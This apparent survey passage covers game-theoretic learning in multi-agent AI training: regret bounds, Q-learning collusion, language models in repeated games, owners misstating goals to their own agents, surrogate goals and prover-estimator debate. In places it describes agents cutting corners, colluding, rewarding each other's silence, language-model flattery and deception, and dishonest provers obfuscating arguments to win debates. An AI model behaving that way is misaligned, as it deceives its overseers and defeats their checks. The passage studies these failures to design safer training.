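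Hartline also describes a stricter standard, swap regret, which measures how much a learner would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action. Learners with low swap regret approach a correlated equilibrium, in which every action is a best reply given what it reveals about the others' play. The alternating pattern also meets this standard. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game in a reasonable time, so no training method can guarantee reaching one quickly in every game.

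Some equilibria attract learners that start nearby. The best-known results concern "follow the regularised leader", a family of learning rules that includes exponential weights. These rules favour strategies that have done well so far but penalise concentrating on a few actions. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) recounts earlier proofs that strict Nash equilibria are stable and attract nearby play in an idealised version of these rules, with continuous time and full information. The paper studies learners with only partial information about payoffs, whose learning is partly random and for whom stability can hold only with high probability.

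How near the agents must start to (H,H) to reach it depends on the rewards. In Game B, suppose both agents are honest with the same probability and gradually shift towards whichever action earns more on average. They move to (H,H) if this probability starts above 1/2 and to (C,C) if it starts below. As with the belief thresholds, a reward error of 0.5 in the worst direction raises this dividing line to 3/4, so two agents that start at 0.7 would end up at (C,C) instead of (H,H). In Game A, the agents become honest from every starting point.

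Mixed equilibria don't attract learners even from nearby. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove that in any finite game, only strict equilibria can be both stable and attracting under follow the regularised leader. The players' average behaviour may still converge, as it does in zero-sum games, while their actual behaviour keeps changing from round to round. This affects auditing schemes, which often have mixed equilibria.

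A designer can choose a learning rule built to find equilibria. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) describes one in which each agent holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays nearly the best reply to it. The agent periodically tests its belief against what the others did and draws a new one at random if the test fails. It sometimes explores by drawing a new belief even after a pass, more often when its expected reward is low. In any finite game, if the rule's settings are suitable and exploration is very rare, the agents spend almost all their time in approximate Nash equilibria. If all agents also translate rewards into exploration in the same way, these are the equilibria that give the worst-off agent the most.

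In Game B the rule would favour (H,H), where each agent gets 5, over (C,C), where each gets 2. But the rule compares reward levels, so the earlier 10-point bonus for having a partner that cuts corners would make it favour (C,C) instead. A reward error can therefore change which equilibrium training selects even if it changes no agent's best reply.

### Copying expert play

Training on demonstrations avoids the proxy reward, since the agents copy experts who play well. *Matching Multiple Experts* analyses how exploitable the copies are in games with many steps, where the agents' actions change the state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the previous one's. The Nash gap is the most that any agent could gain by changing its copied policy while the others keep theirs. With rewards between −1 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 2/(1 − γ), which is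 200 for γ = 0.99.

If the experts visit every state and the copies reproduce exactly how often the experts take each action in each state, the copies play the experts' equilibrium. If either condition fails, the copies can be far from equilibrium. In one example with three states, the experts always choose the same action as each other and average a reward of 2/3 per step. The copies visit each state exactly as often as the experts do, but one of them takes a different action and gets −1 at every step. The gap from equilibrium is at least (5/3)/(1 − γ), which is 167 out of a possible 200 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

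Matching the actions as well does not help if a deviating agent can lead the others into states that the demonstrations don't cover. The gap can then still grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as the largest possible gap does.

If the experts' strategies are dominant, weakly or strictly, the paper proves that

Nash gap ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of agents and ε is the copying error. To find ε, take the states that the experts visit, add up the absolute differences between the copy's and the expert's action probabilities, and average over those states. The error of the worst copy is ε. The bound holds because an agent's best reply to imperfect copies is still its own expert's strategy. All it can gain by deviating is the difference between the expert's performance and its copy's, and that difference is small when the copies are accurate.

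Over many steps, the bound is useful only if the copies are very accurate. For two agents and γ = 0.99, it improves on the trivial limit of 200 only when ε is below 0.005, and it guarantees a gap below 1 only when ε is below 0.000025. For other equilibria, the numerator has an extra term that measures how far an agent's best reply moves when the others' policies change slightly. In some games, this term makes the bound trivial.

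### Cooperation where defection is dominant

The regret bound covers learners with low regret, but some widely used algorithms don't have low regret. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) simulates two learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent has 2 dollars and either invests them in a shared pool or keeps them. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. The table gives an agent's payoffs.

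| Own action | Other's action | Payoff | Payoff if g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | Invest | 2g | 3.6 |
| Keep | Invest | 2 + g | 3.8 |
| Invest | Keep | g | 1.8 |
| Keep | Keep | 2 | 2 |

Keeping the money, which counts as defection, always earns 2 − g more than investing it (0.2 more when g is 1.8), so defection is strictly dominant.

Both agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's long-run value. An agent took the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and otherwise picked at random. It then moved the chosen action's estimate 5% of the way towards the value it had just observed and left the other estimate unchanged. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not follow a strategy of punishing defection. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, and there were at least 100 runs for each value of g.

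At low values of g, the agents learned to defect. At high values, they spent most of their time cooperating, in irregular cycles:

1. While both cooperate, occasional random defections earn more than cooperation, and the estimate for defection slowly rises.
2. One agent starts to defect. Cooperating alone pays badly, so the other soon follows.
3. Mutual defection pays only 2, and the estimate for defection falls quickly because both agents now defect in almost every round.
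4. The agents rarely try cooperation during this phase, so its estimate stays close to the value of mutual cooperation. Once the estimate for defection has dropped below it, both return to cooperating.

Each agent thus compares defecting beside a defector, which yields 2, with cooperating beside a cooperator, which yields 3.6. Dominance instead depends on comparing the agent's own actions while the partner's action is held fixed. The result is consistent with the regret bound, because an agent that mostly cooperates when g is 1.8 has a regret of nearly 0.2 per round, which does not shrink with time.

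Banchio and Mantegazza also analysed a continuous-time approximation in which both agents start with the same estimates. Cooperation can persist when the exploration rate, the share of rounds in which an agent chooses at random, is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). For g = 1.8 the limit is 67%, far above the 10% used in the simulations. At 10% exploration, the approximation implies that the agents prefer cooperation about 99% of the time.

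Updating the estimates of all actions at the same rate fixes this. Banchio and Mantegazza prove, in the same kind of approximation, that an agent in their class of learners then learns its dominant strategy, whatever algorithms the other agents use. If the strategy is only weakly dominant, the other agents must also keep playing every action occasionally. One way to equalise the rates is to calculate, after each round, what the other action would have earned against the same opposing move. A designer who controls the training environment may be able to find this out by rerunning the round with only that agent's action changed.

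Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, dispute that cooperation lasts. They study the discrete algorithm directly, in a class of two-player games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and price competition. They prove that if the agents keep exploring, but increasingly rarely, only the Nash equilibrium survives in the long run. Their simulations also contradict some predictions of the continuous-time theory. At moderate values of g, cutting exploration from 10% to 0.001% made cooperation less common, whereas the theory predicts it should become more common. They attribute the mismatch to the continuous-time approximation, which keeps the two agents' estimates identical. In the actual algorithm, small differences build up until the agents fall into mutual defection, which is hard to leave.

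The two papers' results differ less in practice than they appear to, because training has to stop at some point. Xu and Zhao lengthened their runs as exploration became rarer, from 100,000 rounds at an exploration rate of 10% to a billion at 0.001%. In some of their price-competition settings, the agents had not reached the equilibrium after 10 billion rounds. Convergence also slows sharply as g rises and the margin shrinks. When the margin is small, agents may therefore be certain to settle on a strictly dominant action eventually, yet still favour another action throughout any training run of practical length.

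These learners each stored two numbers, which makes them very different from a language model in training. But the trap requires only that an agent rarely revises its estimate of an action it rarely takes. A language model could meet that condition, because reinforcement learning generally rewards it only for answers it produced.

### Dominance in one round and over many rounds

Agents with memory can also cooperate because a strategy in a repeated game is a plan that can react to earlier rounds, so an action that is dominant in each round taken alone need not be part of a dominant plan.

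In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. Constant cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) and constant defection is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is better whenever γ exceeds 1/3. Defection is better against a partner that always defects, so the repeated game has no dominant strategy.

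Repeated play can also reward cutting corners in Game A. A partner might be honest in the first round and stay honest afterwards only if the agent cut corners in that round. Constant honesty then earns the agent 5 in the first round and 4 in each later round. Cutting corners in the first round and working honestly afterwards earns 3 and then 5 per round, which is better if γ exceeds 2/3. Such a partner would be odd in a programming task, but agents that inspect each other could well reward each other's silence. A designer can block these arrangements by giving the agents no record of earlier rounds and training each action only on its own round's reward.

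The regret bound still holds in repeated games, but it treats the other agents' actions as fixed, so it doesn't account for how they would have reacted if the learner had acted differently. A no-regret learner facing the partner that punishes defection ends up defecting and gets 1 per round when it could have had 3. Hartline reports that an opponent can exploit some no-regret learners to get more than it could by committing to a fixed strategy in advance, but can't do this against learners with low swap regret.

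Xu and Zhao describe pricing simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple Q-learning agents that could see past prices learned to keep prices high by punishing competitors that undercut them.

### Language models in repeated games

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether language models approach equilibrium without being trained to do so. Kang describes the results of earlier experiments as mixed. Models often departed from equilibrium play, and small changes in a prompt's wording could markedly change their behaviour.

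Kang's theorem describes agents that learn during play. Each agent updates its beliefs about the others' strategies, draws one hypothesis at random according to those beliefs, and plays a best reply to it. If the initial beliefs give some weight to the others' true strategies, and the game is outside a class that includes rock-paper-scissors, the agents' play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. This guarantee is weak for a designer because the same game can have very different equilibria. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ above 1/3, permanent defection and cooperation backed by the threat of punishment are both Nash equilibria.

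In a second result, short-sighted agents, which predict only the others' next actions and respond to those, approach an equilibrium of the single-round game. If every agent has a strictly dominant action, that game has only one equilibrium, so short-sighted agents should find it.

Kang tested three versions of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games: the plain model, a short-sighted version prompted to predict and then act, and a far-sighted version that evaluated whole plans against a guess at its opponent's strategy. The simulations agreed with the theory, which predicts that short-sighted agents often find a one-round equilibrium but generally can't sustain outcomes that depend on future rewards, while far-sighted agents can. This is a problem for designers who rely on one-round dominance, because the agent that reasons better has grounds to abandon the dominant action.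 Each model played against copies of itself, so the tests are weaker evidence about agents from different developers.

*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* instead fine-tuned the weights of two models of roughly 4 billion parameters, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, on about 32,000 episodes of expert play. The games included an eight-round Prisoner's Dilemma, auctions, negotiation and a simplified poker. Copying the experts made both models easier to exploit in every game, and too cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The imitation results would lead us to expect this, since the experts' strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma included tit-for-tat, which is not dominant.

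Reinforcement learning with a penalty for being exploitable then reversed much of the damage. In poker, whose equilibrium is mixed, the best saved versions of both models gave the test opponents no advantage. This doesn't show that they reached equilibrium, because opponents outside the test pool might still have exploited them. Later versions drifted into degenerate betting until the experimenters constrained the model to stay closer to its starting point. The drift fits the theorem that mixed equilibria don't attract learners, though it could have other causes.

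The same experiments showed that a penalty in the stated reward can have no effect on training. The method scored each attempt relative to its group's average, so a penalty shared by every attempt in the group shifted the average by the same amount and cancelled out. In a preliminary test on the Prisoner's Dilemma, 100 training steps with such a penalty left the exploitability score at about 0.33, the same as the untrained model's. A revised version reached 0.312 by step 35, a small improvement. The paper credits this change to penalties that vary between attempts, but its printed algorithm still subtracts a single shared penalty within each round, which would also cancel. Anyone who proves a guarantee for a reward should therefore check that every term in the reward affects the training updates.

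### Reward and learned goals

*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the assumption that a trained system pursues its reward. On this view, reward reinforces whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour, which shapes the policy during training without necessarily making reward its goal.

The regret bound still holds despite this objection, because it depends only on the agent's actions in training, not its motives. If training produces low regret in a game with a strictly dominant action, the agent has mostly played that action, for whatever reason. The objection applies to the agent's behaviour outside training. A dominance guarantee is valuable because it covers every partner, but that reasoning assumes the agent would work out its best reply to a partner it has never met.

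Suppose an agent trains in Game A only with honest partners. It earns 5 per round whether it is always honest or starts honest and then copies its partner's previous action, so the training rewards don't favour either policy. With a partner that cuts corners, the copying policy would soon earn 1 per round, while constant honesty would earn 4. An agent that knew the payoffs and cared about them would stay honest, but this training didn't require the agent to become one that does.

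The remedy is to include the unusual cases in training. If the agent regularly meets partners that cut corners, and the proxy still rewards honesty beside them, a policy of copying them accumulates regret. This takes a lot of training for large groups, because the number of combinations of behaviour multiplies with each added agent. We can therefore be confident that a trained system will follow its dominant strategy only in the situations it was trained on, even if the proof covers more.

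### Agents with a wrong model of the world

An agent may pursue its reward faithfully and still choose badly because it misunderstands how its actions lead to rewards. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk-Nash rationalizability, a concept from economics, to this case. The agent has a set of possible models of its environment, which may not include the true one. It adopts the models that best fit the data its own actions generate, then takes the action that looks best under those models. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the data it produces leads the agent to beliefs that justify taking it again. The set of rationalizable actions is broader and also allows for endless cycling between actions.

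Game A shows how this can lead an agent to choose a dominated action. Suppose the partner is always honest, so honest work earns 5 and cutting corners earns 3. The agent can only consider models in which cutting corners earns 1 more than honest work, and it learns the overall level of rewards from experience. If it cuts corners and gets 3, it concludes that honest work would have earned 2, and if it works honestly and gets 5, it concludes that cutting corners would have earned 6. Cutting corners is therefore its only rationalizable action, even though honest work is strictly dominant. Raising the reward for honest work to 50 would not help, because the agent would then conclude that cutting corners earns 51.

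Xu and colleagues use a theorem from Esponda and Pouzo that every action such an agent keeps returning to is rationalizable in this sense. The theorem assumes that the agent is a Bayesian learner, that its environment doesn't change, and that its beliefs come to concentrate on the best-fitting models. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system is certain to be safe only if all its rationalizable actions are acceptable, and that Nash guarantees fail for agents with wrong models.

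The Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma are a documented case of agents with a wrong model. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that these learners estimate an action's value as if it depended on that action alone, when it also depends on the other agent. This error is part of the algorithm, where anyone can inspect it, but it is much harder to establish how a language model represents its environment.

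Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano, reproduced the patterns their theory predicts for flattery and deception, and they take this to rule out standard equilibrium models. That conclusion is too strong. Their account of flattery combines an agent that confuses approval with accuracy with feedback that sometimes rewards agreeing with a mistaken user. Such feedback is an ordinary reward error, and an agent that modelled it perfectly would also have reason to flatter.

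The result also applies more to how an agent plans than to how training changes it. Exponential weights, which has no model of the world, would try both actions in the example and shift towards honesty because honesty earns more. A system trained by reinforcement could likewise become honest in the situations it was trained on, but then decide to cut corners in a new one by reasoning from its own mistaken predictions.

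## Owners who gain by misstating their goals to their own agents

So far the proxy reward has differed from the true payoff by accident. When several owners, each with its own true payoff, send agents into the same game, an owner may gain by deliberately giving its agent a reward that differs from that payoff. Online advertisers, for example, tell bidding software what a click is worth to them, and the software then bids for them in repeated auctions. An advertiser that enters a false value is training its own agent on a proxy.

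### A profitable misstatement

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study the game between the owners. Each owner declares its payoffs to its agent once. The agents then play many rounds, using no-regret learning on the declared payoffs. They see one another's past actions but not one another's declared payoffs. The table gives a version of the paper's main example.

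| Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Owner 1's true payoff | Owner 2's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 1 | 3 |
| Top | Right | 3 | 4 |
| Bottom | Left | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom | Right | 4 | 1 |

Owner 2's payoffs in the Bottom row could be any two numbers that differ by 1, as long as both are below 4. Owner 1 can misstate only c, its payoff for Top against Left. The true value of c is 1.

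1. If both owners tell the truth, Bottom is strictly dominant for Agent 1, which learns to play it. Agent 2 then learns that Left is its best reply, and Owner 1 gets 2.
2. Suppose Owner 1 declares c = 5. Agent 1 now prefers Top when Agent 2 plays Left (5 against 2), but still prefers Bottom when Agent 2 plays Right (4 against 3).
3. Agent 2 prefers Right beside Top and Left beside Bottom, so no pure combination is stable. The declared game has a single, mixed equilibrium, and the agents' average play approaches it.
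4. If Agent 2 plays Left with probability q, Agent 1 is indifferent when 5q + 3(1 − q) = 2q + 4(1 − q), so q is 1/4. The same calculation for Agent 2 shows that Agent 1 plays Top half the time.
5. In true payoffs, Top now earns Owner 1 an average of 2.5 and Bottom earns 3.5. Owner 1 therefore gets 3 instead of 2.

Owner 1 earns more from a larger misstatement. For any c above 3, Agent 2 plays Left with probability 1/(c − 1), and Owner 1 gets 3.5 − 2/(c − 1), which is 3.4 when c is 21 and approaches 3.5 as c grows.

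Agent 1 plays badly under the true payoffs. With c at 5, always choosing Bottom against Agent 2's current play would earn it 3.5 per round, which is 0.5 more than it earns now. But Agent 2 would then go back to Left, and Owner 1's payoff would return to 2.

### Why the truth is not dominant for the owner

A dominance comparison holds the other agents' actions fixed, but an owner choosing what to declare can't assume they will stay fixed, because its agent's behaviour determines what the other agent learns. Misstating its goal gives Owner 1 the first mover's position in a Stackelberg game. If Owner 1 could commit to Top, Agent 2 would reply with Right and Owner 1 would get 3. If Owner 1 could commit to playing Top slightly more than half the time, Agent 2 would still reply with Right, and Owner 1 would get almost 3.5.

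Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, in games solvable by iterated dominance, an owner gains by misstating its payoffs to its agent if it would get more by committing to a strategy first than it gets in the truthful equilibrium. The result requires that the owner have enough freedom in what it declares. The owner can then declare payoffs that make its preferred commitment a dominant strategy. Its agent learns that strategy, and the other agent learns the best reply.

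An owner has this motive only if it gains from commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner that commits its agent to cooperating gets 0 if the rival owner is truthful, because the rival's agent defects anyway. In Game A, an owner also has nothing to gain if the other owner tells its agent the truth, because that agent is honest whatever its partner does.

Declaring true payoffs is still not a dominant strategy for the owners in Game A. Suppose Owner 2 declares payoffs that make Agent 2 honest only if Agent 1 cuts corners more than a tenth of the time. If Owner 1 declares its true payoffs, Agent 1 is always honest, so Agent 2 cuts corners and Owner 1 gets 4. Owner 1 can get about 4.8 by instead declaring payoffs that make Agent 1 cut corners about a tenth of the time and keep Agent 2 honest in nearly every round.

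Second-price auctions are a more practical example. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that owners of learning agents nevertheless gain by misstating their values to those agents. In first-price auctions, where truthful bidding is not dominant, owners prefer to tell their agents the truth.

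Misstatements can also help the other owner. After Owner 1 has declared a very large c, Owner 2 can declare a payoff of almost 4 instead of 3 for playing Left against Top. The agents then play Top and Right nearly all the time, and the owners get almost 3 and 4 respectively, which is better for both than the truthful result. In Game B, an owner that declares honesty to be dominant ensures that its partner's agent also learns to be honest, so the agents can't settle on (C,C).

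In other games the misstatements cancel out. Kolumbus and Nisan examine variants of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ. In one variant, an owner raises its average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by reporting a payoff of 2 as 1, if the other owner is truthful. When both misstate their payoffs optimally, each gets the same as if both had told the truth.

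### Managers with distorted objectives

Economists call this strategic delegation. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) showed that a firm's owner can sometimes earn more profit by giving its manager a goal other than profit. A typical contract rewards profit with weight α and sales revenue with weight 1 − α, so the manager maximises revenue minus α times cost. The manager therefore acts as if costs were only α times their real level, which means a sales bonus has the same effect as understating costs.

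Kolumbus and Nisan analyze a duopoly of this kind, which is rescaled here to give whole numbers. Two firms each choose how much to produce at a unit cost of 60, and the price is 120 minus their total output. A manager who believes the unit cost is x and faces a rival output of q produces (120 − x − q)/2. If both managers believe the true cost, each firm produces 20, the price is 80 and each firm earns 400.

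If Owner 1 states a cost of 45, its manager produces 30 and the rival cuts back to 15. The price falls to 75, but Firm 1 sells enough to earn 450. Owner 2 has the same incentive. In the equilibrium between the owners, both state a cost of 48, which is equivalent to putting a 20% weight on revenue. Each firm then produces 24 and earns 288, at a price of 72.

The effect on profit reverses if the firms compete on price. Suppose each firm sells 40 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, at a unit cost of 7. If both owners state the true cost, both managers charge 18. If Owner 1 overstates the cost as 8.5, its manager charges 18.8 and the rival raises its price to 18.2. In equilibrium, both owners state 8.5 and both managers charge 19.

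| Competition | Stated unit costs | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 60 and 60 (true) | 400 | 400 |
| Quantity | 45 and 60 | 450 | 225 |
| Quantity | 48 and 48 | 288 | 288 |
| Price | 7 and 7 (true) | 242 | 242 |
| Price | 8.5 and 7 | 243 | 251 |
| Price | 8.5 and 8.5 | 252 | 252 |

The difference comes from how the rival responds. When firms compete on quantity, a firm produces less if its rival produces more, so each owner wants an aggressive manager, but both firms are worse off when both managers are aggressive. Under price competition, each owner wants a restrained manager because a firm raises its price when its rival does, and both firms gain at their customers' expense.

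Misstating costs in quantity competition doesn't always hurt both owners. Kolumbus and Nisan show that if one firm's costs are low enough, its owner can increase the firm's profit by understating them to its agent so far that the rival stops producing.

### What the other side has to observe

Strategic delegation works only if the other side responds to the distorted objective. Suppose both firms produce 24 under sales bonuses, but Owner 1 can secretly change its manager's contract. If Firm 2 keeps producing 24, a manager who uses the true cost produces 18, and Firm 1 earns 324 instead of 288. Owner 1 would therefore drop the bonus. Owner 2 would reason the same way, and both firms would return to an output of 20. The classical models avoid this by assuming that each manager sees the other's contract before acting and that the owners can't revise the contracts in secret.

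In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, repeated play replaces a visible contract. Agent 2 doesn't need to know what Owner 1 declared, because it learns how Agent 1 behaves. This works only if Agent 2 keeps learning while it plays against Agent 1. If Agent 2 had learned to play Left elsewhere and no longer adapted, Agent 1 with c = 5 would play Top, and Owner 1 would get 1 instead of 2.

Owner 1 also has to keep its declaration unchanged. When Agent 2 plays Right three quarters of the time, Owner 1 could correct the declaration and earn about 3.5 per round until Agent 2 adjusted. The model rules this out by fixing the declarations at the start. Its results also describe averages over very long play, so they may apply poorly to agents that meet only a few times.

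Rivals may be able to observe an owner's commitment more directly when the owner uses an AI agent. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another, for instance by using its source code. They suggest simulation could make trust and cooperation easier. Simulation would also make a distorted objective effective from the first round, since a rival could predict the agent's behaviour without having played against it.

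When agents from different organisations interact, an owner may have a reason to misstate its goals to its own agent in order to influence a rival owner. A guarantee that assumes truthful rewards may then not hold, even if every organisation can specify its goals perfectly. This motive doesn't arise when one developer sets every agent's rewards, because there is no rival owner to influence.

### Separating misalignment from failure to cooperate

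Delegation may go badly for the owners because of an agent's goal or because of how the agents interact. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposes measures that distinguish these two causes. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway (A) and a beachfront road (B), and they slow each other down if they choose the same route.

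| First car | Second car | Cars' rewards | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| A | B | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| B | A | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| B | B | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

Route A is strictly dominant for both cars, so both take it, and the passengers average 2.5. They would average 5 if the first car took the beachfront, which its passenger prefers.

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each with a maximum of 1:

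- Individual alignment compares an agent's reward with its owner's payoff after rescaling both. It is 1 if they express the same preferences and 0 if they express opposite ones.
- Individual capability is the share of the attainable range that an agent secures, given what the others do. A best reply scores 1 and the worst reply scores 0.
- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to the preferences of the group as a whole, with more weight on agents that have more at stake.
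- Collective capability is how well the agents can work together despite their differences.

The two individual measures describe control, and the two collective ones describe cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect control, where every agent shares its owner's preferences and plays a best reply, the only equilibrium can leave the owners with almost none of what they could have gained. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma where two cooperators get 100 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 101 while the other player gets −1. In equilibrium each owner gets 100 less than under mutual cooperation, in a game where the highest and lowest payoffs differ by 102.

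A short calculation shows how the two kinds of failure combine. Let the owners' loss be how far their average payoff falls below the highest average they could have had, and let the agents' shortfall be the same quantity for the agents' rewards. If every reward is within δ of the corresponding payoff, the highest average payoff is at most δ above the highest average reward, and the actual average payoff is at most δ below the actual average reward. Therefore

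owners' loss ≤ agents' shortfall + 2δ.

The 2δ bound on individual regret leaves out the shortfall. For the cars, δ is 3 and the bound on the loss is 7, well above the actual loss of 2.5, but the actual loss divides exactly into two parts. The cars' rewards average 3 when they could have averaged 4, so failure to cooperate accounts for 1. The other 1.5 comes from differences between the rewards and the passengers' payoffs. This split makes sense only if the rewards and payoffs are on the same scale, which is why Sourbut and colleagues rescale before comparing.

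Individual alignment can't show whether a dominance guarantee survives, because it also counts differences between reward and payoff that don't affect an agent's choice between its own actions. With one permitted choice of scaling, the measure equals 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between reward and payoff over all combinations of actions. In Game A, the harmless 10-point bonus for having a partner that cuts corners scores 0.21. The 4-point bonus for cutting corners scores higher, at 0.23, even though it makes cutting corners dominant.

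### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

An owner can also deliberately give an agent a proxy goal to make conflict less harmful. In 2017 Baumann proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers a version in which the agent cares equally about the original goal and the surrogate.

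Suppose Alice demands 10 from an owner's agent and threatens to leak the owner's files, which would mean a loss of 50 for the owner. The agent gives in 80% of the time, and Alice carries out the threat when it refuses, so the owner's expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18. The owner now trains the agent to treat the deletion of a worthless file as equally bad. If Alice threatens deletion instead, the agent gives in as often as before, so she still gets 8 on average. But the owner loses nothing when the agent refuses, so the owner's expected loss falls to 8. The owner gains because the proxy overstates the harm of deleting the worthless file by 50.

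Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced. These are changes to the agents' instructions that leave every owner at least as well off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. Owners therefore don't need to predict which equilibrium their agents will play or who has the stronger bargaining position. In the example, the owner gains whether its agent gives in 80% of the time or 20%, provided the agent gives in to the new threat as often as it would have to the original one.

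Alice may ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps because she doesn't believe or understand it. *Implementing surrogate goals* acknowledges that the goal has to be credible. In its version, the agent responds to the original threat as it did before, so the owner is no worse off if Alice still threatens a leak. Unlike a commitment never to give in to threats, the surrogate goal also doesn't harm Alice, so she has less reason to resist it.

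Kolumbus and Nisan's results suggest a harder objection. Once Alice threatens only the worthless file, the owner would do better with an agent that always refuses, because the owner loses nothing if she carries out the threat. If Alice suspects that the owner has done this, she will go back to threatening a leak. To prevent this, the owner must commit to the agent's responses as well as to its goal, and Alice must be able to check that the agent treats both threats alike. If she can't, the owner's temptation to misstate its own goals undermines the arrangement.

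*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses the owners' incentives in a setting where each owner submits a program that can read the other's code. If the default programs would reach an outcome worse than necessary for both owners, programs that can renegotiate replace it with a better one. The paper shows that, under mild conditions on the owners' beliefs, each owner prefers a program that can renegotiate. This answers the objection only if the programs can read each other's code, which few agents from competing companies can do today.

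## Debate: from a Stackelberg guarantee to dominant strategies

Debate is a training game for questions that people can't easily judge. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and defends its answer, and a second, the challenger, looks for mistakes. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner, and this verdict sets both systems' rewards. These rewards are a proxy because they depend on whether the answer convinces the judge, while the true payoff depends on whether it is correct. Debate therefore works only if correct answers are easier to defend than wrong ones.

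In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version in which the debaters break a hard question into easier ones and pursue only one at each step, until they reach one the judge can answer. They proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, a judge with limited computing power can settle problems far too complex for the judge to solve alone.

Barnes showed in 2020 why that assumption matters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, which can be so hard to find that encryption relies on the difficulty. A dishonest prover says that such a number is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both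 debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither can tell which, so the challenger will probably dispute a true claim and the wrong answer will win. This is called an obfuscated argument. A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by making the prover write out its whole argument in advance, which gives up the main saving that debate offers.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published their own solution in 2025. The challenger, now called the estimator, only has to give probabilities instead of finding the false sub-claim.

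1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small initial reward, which is larger if the estimator considers the prover's answer likely.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into sub-claims that settle it under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote.
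3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original question, the estimator pays the prover in proportion to the difference, provided the prover named the right direction. If it named the wrong one, the prover pays.
4. The prover picks a sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it with stakes ρ times as high.
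5. In the last round, the judge's verdict on a simple claim replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can state that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be, which gives each a 90% probability of being true. This is consistent with its view that the prover's answer is wrong, so it incurs no penalty in step 3. The prover will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which the 90% estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

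An honest prover needs two further assumptions. Provability means the prover can correctly answer every sub-claim that may come up. Stability limits how quickly small errors add up. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe. With ρ = 4, an estimator that is off by 0.4 on the main question can avoid a loss in step 3 only by being off by at least 0.1 on some sub-claim. The honest prover picks that sub-claim, and because the stakes are now four times as high, the estimator gains nothing by delaying.

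An honest prover loses if it has only unstable arguments for a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The 2026 version corrects the main theorem of their earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, whereas the new definition limits the error of each sub-claim separately.

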